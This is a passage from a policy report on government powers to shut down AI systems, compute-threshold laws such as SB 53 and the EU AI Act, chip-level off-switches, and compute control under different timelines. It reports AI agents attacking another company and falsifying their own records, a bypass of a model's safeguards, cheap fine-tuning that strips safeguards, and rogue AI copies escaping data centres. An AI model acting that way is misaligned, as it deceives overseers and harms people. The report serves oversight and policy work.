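A government can know about an attack without knowing where it comes from. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, they needed to know who was responsible, but about a week passed in the game before RAND told them that nobody controlled the agents. Finding the source in the real incident took slightly longer, even though the two companies involved cooperated. They made the connection when OpenAI found stolen login details that Hugging Face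 had already replaced, but a developer with something to hide would not have shared what it knew.

Cloud providers could speed up the search. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules. A provider knows which customer is renting which machines, even if it cannot see the customer's data. In an emergency, a government would want every large provider to check the victim's evidence against those records within an hour or so. That would require an agreed format for the evidence, staff on call at each provider and legal permission to share what they find.

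### Who can give the order

The American government has already forced a company to take AI models offline. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

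The order shows that the US government can act within hours against a cooperative company. It is a weak precedent for stopping a dangerous system, because it restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop running them. A company that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans. The government has published neither the order nor its legal basis, which was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. An export law may not cover a model that an American company runs for its own American researchers.

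The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also fits the problem badly. It lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. He could use it to cut off a foreign customer of an American data center, but it would be hard to apply to an accident inside an American company.

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that Congress meant the act to secure supplies, and that restricting access to models requires an explicit grant of power. A president might try to claim a data center's capacity for defense work, displacing whatever was running there, but a court could well reject this as a pretext. The act also needs periodic renewal, and the latest extension Lawfare describes ran only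 through September 2026.

Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close facilities for wire communication once he has proclaimed a war or a threat of war. Disconnecting a data center would stop AI agents running there from attacking anyone over the internet, though they could keep running. It is unclear whether a law written for telephone and telegraph lines applies to data centers.

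Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, considered the economic powers, the Defense Production Act and export rules particularly promising for overseeing frontier AI, but concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

A bill introduced in July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give the Department of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order developers to do so. Developers that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Congress had not passed the bill by early October.

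Accounts of the bill differ on when the department could act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to systems that *could* cause catastrophic harm. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) refers to a deployed model that *causes* it. Under the second version, the department could not have acted against OpenAI's research model, because the company had not deployed it and the damage it did was limited.

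Other jurisdictions have also left gaps. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven:

- **European Union.** The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to stop it, and a business using one must suspend it in some circumstances. No public authority can order such a system to halt while it is operating. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but that may not stop the developer from using it internally.
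- **United Kingdom.** Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Ministers could make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Parliament did not write with AI in mind.
- **China.** Two sets of rules contain binding provisions, but these apply to services offered to users and do not halt the system behind them. The gap probably matters less in China, where few companies would refuse an urgent instruction from the state.

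### Carrying out the order

Barnett and colleagues think shutting down an AI system that is confined to data centers is technically fairly simple. The operator can end the program, disconnect the network or cut the power. A cloud provider can do this without the developer's help. During the July attack, Hugging Face asked the hosting company Modal to lock the agents out of a machine it hosted for a customer. Perez wants governments to have emergency authority to directly order the companies that own the infrastructure to take such steps.

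An operator also has to know everything it is running. Six days after staff reported that the whole model family was shut down, OpenAI found the version they had missed. That version received little use, but one forgotten copy could be enough to restart an attack.

People often fail to stop a harmful AI system even when they can. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in 972 of them. In about a third of those cases, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. In most of the others, the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to require their use. These figures probably understate how often people stop AI systems in time, because a database of reported harms will include few cases where someone prevented the harm.

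The pattern was different for AI that acts on its own. Of the 35 cases in which a stop was possible in principle but unavailable, 30 lacked the technology to carry it out. Half of those 30 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about data centers.

Officials may hesitate to order a shutdown because shutdowns also do harm. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, mentions British lawmakers' concern that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline. She would give companies written notice, time to fix the problem and a right of appeal, with a full shutdown as the last resort. This process is sensible for a flaw in a model's safeguards, but too slow for an attack in progress. A law could cover both cases by allowing an immediate stop that expires after a few days unless the government justifies it to a court.

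An emergency shutdown also needs rules for ending it. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide after nineteen days, once Anthropic had trained a filter against the bypass. Mythos 5 returned only to about 100 vetted American institutions. Maldonado objects that the government published no standard for either the shutdown or the restart. A company that does not know how to get a shutdown lifted has more reason to resist the next order or to keep quiet about a flaw.

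### Chips that need permission to run

An order is useless if the operator ignores it or has hidden the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a hardware version of offline licensing, the Compute Pause Button's method of making chips stop unless an authority renews their licenses. It would work in four steps:

1. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
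2. The authority uses a secret key to sign a license that works only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the chip's allowance of operations.
4. Computing uses up the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs.

Each chip would contain thousands of these circuits, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. The authority would never have to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

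The drawback is delay. If licenses last a week and renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips will still be running three and a half days after the authority stops issuing licenses. Daily licenses would reduce that to 12 hours, but a day-long network failure could then shut down every chip. Cutting the power is faster if somebody can reach the site. The two methods work well together because a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance and cannot restart without a new license.

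Engineers cannot add the circuits to finished chips. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip includes the circuits, chips with them would provide about 70% of compute after one year and 91% after two. The remaining 9% would equal all the compute that existed when the change began, minus any chips that had worn out. Some existing chips could use the less secure firmware version instead.

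The signing key would be an extremely valuable target. A thief could use it to license any number of chips, and someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several independent parties to approve each license, but he doesn't specify who those parties would be. A government that controlled the key alone could shut down a foreign rival or a domestic company that had displeased it. A mistake could also stop a hospital's computers along with a dangerous model.

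In his essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way for the world to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare. Large-scale AI hardware would need signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could abuse the system by switching off only one country's chips.

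This protects against favoritism but makes the switch a poor tool for an ordinary emergency. Stopping one runaway system would mean stopping nearly all large-scale AI, so the signatories would be very reluctant to act. Any one of the three could also cause a global shutdown by refusing to sign. A 99% cut to the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would have left about 171,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a developer that had them all to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under six months. Buterin's proposal is better suited to slowing a dangerous period of AI development than to ending an attack.

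### Copies that have escaped

Once a system has copied itself beyond the operator's machines, turning off the original is not enough. Investigators might find copies in a few data centers by tracing internet addresses. Barnett and colleagues think it could be effectively impossible to find copies scattered across personal computers or a network of hijacked machines. They suggest making it harder for a system to spread by having cloud providers, online banks and freelance work sites verify their customers' identities. Power grids and stock markets would also need safeguards that keep one failure from spreading.

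For open models, which no order can recall, Maldonado notes that governments can intervene most effectively before publication.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for RAND, considers using specialized AI, electromagnetic pulses, or a global internet shutdown against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study finds none of these options reliable and warns of catastrophic side effects. Governments therefore have to act while a dangerous system is still in data centers they can find. They might have very little time to do so if the system could run well on a few ordinary computers.

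### Exercises and disclosures that would test the capacity

RAND's exercise tested what senior officials would recommend, but not whether anyone could carry out those recommendations. A fuller drill could use a harmless program running on several companies' machines. One team would try to trace the program using only the evidence a victim would have. An official would then issue a real order, and the operators would have to stop every copy, including a few the organizers had put where the operators did not expect them. The organizers would record how long each step took and how many copies survived.

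Shutdown drills should happen without warning, sometimes at night or on a holiday, because a government that can stop a workload only when everyone expects the test is not prepared for an emergency. Some drills should include falsified logs or a company that disputes the order.

Companies could publish how long they take to reach a complete stop after a serious alert, and say which employees can halt a test without asking permission. Governments could name the office that would order a shutdown, the law it would use and the evidence it would need to lift the order. After a real incident, outside investigators need much deeper access. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

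With that access, they could test OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring by mixing records of the July attack with records of ordinary work and checking whether the monitors found the attack without too many false alarms. They should also review the alerts that staff dismissed. If some were as serious as the one on June 27, faster shutdown tools would not solve the company's main problem.

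## What laws triggered by training compute have achieved since 2023

Since January 2026, California has required developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents, but state officials say the law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The law is one of a handful passed since 2023 that use training compute to determine who has legal duties. A halt imposed by treaty would rely on the same kind of trigger, with far more at stake.

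### Why lawmakers count operations

Developers have to plan how many chips they will use to train a model, and for how long, before anyone can test its abilities. California's SB 53 therefore covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When the state reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders can only estimate it because developers seldom publish their totals.

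A high threshold also spares small developers. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at realistic efficiency takes about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, so no university will reach the threshold unintentionally.

### The laws so far

| Law | Training threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
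| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million in compute | Safety protocols, outside audits, ability to shut models down | Vetoed September 2024 |
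| California SB 53 | 10²⁶; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, set by decree | Risk assessment and a system for handling accidents | In force since January 2026; fines on hold for at least a year |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
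| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |

President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government, but it gave nobody the power to block a model. The White House said in January 2024 that developers had begun reporting, and in September the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule. A month later, xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the first publicly known models above the order's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies filed their reports confidentially, so outsiders cannot judge what officials learned from them.

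Its compute threshold remained in use after its requirements ended. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the threshold as the reference point for most American state bills and a benchmark for the European negotiators.

The EU AI Act imposes light duties, on documentation and copyright, for models trained with at least 10²³ operations, and its heaviest duties from 10²⁵. The act states the heavier duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Companies that sign the code must generally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to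 sign.

The act also has much larger penalties than the American laws. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use them.

South Korea's science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for defying the order is 30 million won, about $20,000. That fine would not deter a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, though losing access to Korean customers might.

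California's SB 1047 would have gone much further than the state laws that followed it. It covered companies that rent out computing clusters as well as developers, and it would have required developers to keep a kill switch. The bills that passed dropped the kill switch requirement, and CSIS observes that they were the more modest proposals, which mirror what companies already do. New York and California also dropped mandatory outside evaluation while their bills were under discussion. Illinois kept it and is the only one of the three states that will require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

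**Federal law.** Congress has not replaced the revoked order with a compute-triggered law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the California governor's office, listed the state's rules for frontier models among the protections at risk. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws with a light national framework. An order in June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

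The US government's order that month restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identified the models by name, so officials did not need to know how much compute was used to train them.

### What California's law has produced

California's SB 53 has the best-documented record, though it is less than a year old. Covered companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

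The act probably has little effect on the frameworks themselves, since its own findings say that the major developers already published them voluntarily. But a broken promise or a misleading safety claim can now lead to a penalty. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the law sets no particular standards for these documents, so each company is largely held to rules it wrote for itself.

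The first public dispute was about this point. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior, that the company had not put them in place, and that the release broke the law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A company can settle such ambiguities in its own favor by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

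The attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Two of its four parts, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, apply only if somebody is killed or injured. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

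The remaining part of the definition comes closest to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law was meant to give early warning, but it missed the clearest warning so far because its definition of an incident mostly covers large harms that have already happened.

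State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, although SB 1047 would also have brought in outside auditors. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor such models for conduct that could break through another organization's security. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI may be motivated by safety, competition or both, but the proposal fills a real gap.

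Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents companies have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the first anonymized summary is due on January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

California has pursued OpenAI by other means. It served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it in November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026) and that the company is a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG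 calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A company can be a public nuisance whatever the size of its training runs, so a victory for the state would provide little evidence about compute thresholds.

Penalties under SB 53 are at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The European maximum for the larger company would be $600 million.

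Supporters defend the law as a way to learn how to regulate AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, and that compulsory disclosure produces the evidence they need to do better. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair defense of a first law, but it depends on the evidence reaching people who can use it. So far, most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's disclosures and from investigators it chose to give access.

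In September, Governor Gavin Newsom moved beyond disclosure by telling state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The order revives parts of the bill he vetoed (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations were due on November 16.

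### How many models cross each line

In May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10²⁶ training operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS counts about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By these counts, the European threshold of 10²⁵ covers about eighteen models, while the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws covers three models from two companies.

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. The list included no Anthropic or Google model above 10²⁶, but both companies are among the three leading developers, and it would be surprising if none of their models had crossed that threshold since. Anthropic evidently expects SB 53 to apply to it, because it published a compliance framework in December 2025. SB 53 also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error, and outsiders find the compute used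 in these later stages especially hard to estimate. A regulator that relied on public data would not have a dependable list of the companies it regulates.

### How capability separates from training compute

If training methods have kept getting three times more efficient each year, the capability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his executive order in October 2023 now takes about 3×10²⁴. A developer could then reproduce it without crossing even the EU's threshold. Chips are also getting cheaper, so more companies can afford to use 10²⁶ operations on an unremarkable model. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 predicted that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine models and miss efficient, dangerous ones.

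Three techniques widen the gap further.

A model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer at inference. Letting it write 100,000 words of reasoning instead of 1,000 takes roughly a hundred times as much computing but adds nothing to its training total. The same model can therefore be much more capable when its user has many chips, and no compute threshold in these laws would account for the difference.

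A small model distilled from a large one can inherit much of its ability. If training took 3×10²⁶ operations for the large model and 10²⁵ for the small one, only the large one counts as a frontier model under California's law. The EU act's preamble counts the computing used to generate training data, which closes part of this gap. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but legislators removed that provision. CSIS thinks they probably realized that a rule naming one technique wouldn't cover later ones.

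A little extra training, or fine-tuning, can remove a model's safeguards. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million.

Defenders of thresholds can answer that a new capability usually appears first in one of the largest training runs, which a threshold will cover. That is enough for a law meant to give the government early notice of new capabilities, but not for one meant to stop them from spreading, because later models will achieve them with less compute than the threshold.

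### Newsom's objection and the revenue test

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or even more dangerous. He also wanted regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted by the R Street Institute). He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

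Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but that is a reason to add rules for them, such as the lower threshold that Biden's order set for models trained on biological data. It does not justify leaving large models alone. His objection applies more strongly to the law he signed a year later, because it kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a revenue test for the main duties. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that DeepSeek's models fall below the threshold even though US government tests found security weaknesses in them.

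European officials can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk, which subjects its developer to the full duties without new legislation. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but legislators dropped even that. Designation is the better answer to Newsom's objection that smaller models can also be dangerous, though someone must first notice the danger.

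The revenue test relies on accounts, which are easier to check than training logs, and it spares small companies the paperwork. But revenue measures past sales, so a start-up could raise billions of dollars, sell nothing and train one of the most capable models in the world without meeting the test. In California, it would still have to report incidents and publish a basic description of each model it released, but it would not have to write a safety framework or report on internal use. The test also would not cover a state project, which has no revenue.

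### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that duties should depend on the company, for example on its annual spending on AI research and development. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which is still far from passage, takes a similar approach. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

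The Hugging Face attack supports this idea, because it came mostly from an unreleased model and OpenAI's failures were in how it supervised tests and handled alerts. Rules about a company's conduct can cover all of its models, including distilled ones and those that gain their ability from long reasoning. They also give developers no reason to keep a training run just below a compute threshold.

A company-based rule would still miss a small team with a very efficient method, and a large company might move risky work to a separate firm. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, which addresses a simple version of the second problem. A supervisor can also combine the two triggers, using spending to identify the companies that need supervision all year and planned training runs to decide when to look more closely.

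### What a halt would need from a threshold

Treaty negotiators can build on these laws, because the United States, the EU, California and South Korea have all measured training compute in the same unit, and SB 53 contains a workable rule about which stages of training to count. But a developer that crosses the threshold under these laws mostly has to write documents that companies were already writing, whereas under a halt it would have to give up the model. Companies have little reason to cheat on a reporting threshold and a strong reason to cheat on a halt, so good compliance with reporting laws would be weak evidence that a halt would hold. None of these laws has tested whether inspectors can catch a developer who lies about its compute.

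A treaty's compute limit would also have to fall as training methods improve, and legislatures are slow. New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to less than a fifth in that time. California's yearly review, whose first report is due on January 1, 2027, can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. A halt would need a technical body that could lower the limit within weeks, and governments that had agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

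A treaty also could not copy the American laws' definition of an incident. If inspectors had to wait for deaths or a billion dollars in damage, they would arrive after the event the treaty was meant to prevent. They would need to hear about agents that escape a test or falsify their records, even if no one was hurt and the model took little compute to train.

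## How timelines and takeoff speed change the value of compute control

A treaty's compute limit would have to fall as fast as training methods improve. Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability shrinks range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A cluster small enough to escape inspection would need most of a decade to become dangerous at the slow rate, but only about two years at the fast one. The same control can therefore be decisive if dangerous AI arrives soon and nearly useless if it arrives late. Its value also depends heavily on how quickly AI improves once it can do its own research.

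### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* traces the threefold figure to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. The highest figure comes from Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later stages of training.

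Scher measured how fast the compute needed to reach a given test score has fallen by tracking the least compute any model had used to reach it. The median across scores was a 16-fold drop a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, partly because an inefficient early model makes later progress look faster. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold. A simpler comparison of two of Alibaba's Qwen models also suggests fast progress. The second came out 7.5 months after the first and did better with about a tenth of the training compute.

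*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that agree on a three- or fourfold rate. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because one source measures training compute, another is a guess by Amodei, and the third is based on the prices of running models.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Catch-up* progress is how fast developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. *Frontier* progress is how fast better methods let the leaders go beyond it. Catching up is usually easier, since followers can distill a stronger model, but Epoch AI notes that distillation does not give anyone access to new capabilities. If a halt began before anyone had built a dangerous model, a cheater would have nothing to copy, so the frontier rate would be the better guide. If such a model already existed and outsiders could use it, the catch-up rate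 would apply.

Small projects may also benefit less from new methods than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested improvements on small models and searched the literature for others. Together, these improvements explained less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency at small scale, although earlier work had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as training runs grow. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶.

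Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so some of the apparent improvement in methods may come from larger runs. If so, capping training compute would also slow algorithmic progress. The evidence is thin, however, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from runs below 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and its best guess for total progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

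### How long a limit on small clusters would last

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, can perform about 2×10²³ in a year at a realistic 4×10¹⁴ operations a second each. They fall short by a factor of 5,000. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* every year, the gap closes after

*t* = ln(5,000) / ln(*r*)

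years. The same formula works for larger hidden clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Shortfall today | Years to close at 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5,000-fold | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 79-fold | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8-fold | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The training run itself would take another year. The calculation assumes steady progress, chips that run without interruption, and a cheater who has the best methods available. It also assumes the cheater starts without an existing model, so a stolen one would shorten the wait. The figure of 10²⁷ is a guess. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the wait grows by about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest.

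Epoch AI calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that methods improved about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, close to what the 16 chips can do. At that rate, the gap would last more than ten years. By contrast, Scher predicted that by September 2026 a model trained with about 1.9×10²³ FLOP would match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier that used 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. If he was right, 16 chips running for a year could now train an equally good model.

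The amount of computing a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). This doesn't affect a limit that counts H100-equivalents, but it would let a buyer with a fixed budget close the 5,000-fold gap in 6.3 years instead of 7.8.

### What each control is worth in four futures

Here, a *short timeline* means dangerous AI arrives by about 2030, and a *long timeline* means it takes a decade or more. In a *fast takeoff*, AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability within months. In a *slow takeoff*, this takes years.

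| | Short timeline, fast takeoff | Short timeline, slow takeoff | Long timeline, fast takeoff | Long timeline, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | May decide who gets there first | Keep a rival some months behind | Weak once China makes enough chips | Weak, perhaps harmful |
| Compute thresholds | Give warning beforehand, little help during takeoff | Useful, especially if they also cover inference | Likely to miss efficient models | Useful only if regulators keep lowering them |
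| Treaties | Only crude ones are possible | Verification could improve along the way | Valuable if already in force | Easiest to prepare, hardest to sustain |
| Emergency powers | Very valuable if prepared in advance | Valuable, with time to learn from mistakes | Depend on switches built into chips | Good for large sites, weaker for small ones |

**Export controls.** Halving China's stock of chips would delay its growth by about seven months. In a six-month takeoff, the leader could finish before its rival starts, but in a five-year takeoff the rival would have similar systems throughout, only seven months later. National chip totals are a poor guide to the six-month case. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough of its chips.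 A government that expected a fast takeoff would have strong reason to concentrate them.

The usual argument against export controls assumes longer timelines. ICLE's *US export controls on AI and semiconductors* says the core of the debate is whether the relevant period is two or three years or a decade or more, because China will probably develop its own chipmaking in the longer period. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need about ten years to catch up and hopes to keep its models within one or two years of American ones until then.

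*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* goes further, arguing that such policy comes too late if timelines are short and is irrelevant if they are long. After readers objected, its author conceded that export controls on chips probably do matter. The argument also leaves out intermediate timelines. If dangerous AI arrives in the early 2030s, today's restrictions will have had time to affect China's models, and China may still be unable to make enough advanced chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment should stay useful longer than controls on finished chips.

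Regulators can use a threshold on training compute to identify which companies to watch before a fast takeoff, but the threshold cannot limit the thousands of AI systems those companies might then run to do research. A slow takeoff gives regulators time to add rules on inference and see which rules companies evade.

A treaty signed in a hurry would have to rely on inspectors, lists of large data centers and power cutoffs. With more time, engineers could develop security features for new chips. If the world's compute kept growing at its present rate, those chips could supply 91% of it two years after production began. If a deal held growth to 1.5-fold a year, reaching the same share would take about six years, unless governments scrapped old chips. A cap on chip production would therefore slow the spread of the hardware that makes a treaty easier to verify.

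Over a long timeline, a treaty depends more and more on restricting research. If a research ban slowed progress in methods from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the 16-chip gap would last about 47 years instead of 7.8. The ban would also have to apply to AI systems that could do the research themselves.

Emergency powers are worth preparing whichever timeline is right, since officials can cut power to any data center they can find. In a fast takeoff, there would be no time to pass a law after the first alarm. Over a long timeline, however, the dangerous system may run on unregistered computers, which only a limit built into the chips could restrict.

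### Does AI-run research need more chips?

Chips may also determine how fast a takeoff is. AI systems that do research could do an enormous amount of thinking, but they would still need computing power to test their ideas. A *software-only intelligence explosion* is a takeoff in which AI systems improve their own methods at an accelerating rate without additional chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the rate at which algorithms improve as

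*Ȧ* = *θA*^*φ* · *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

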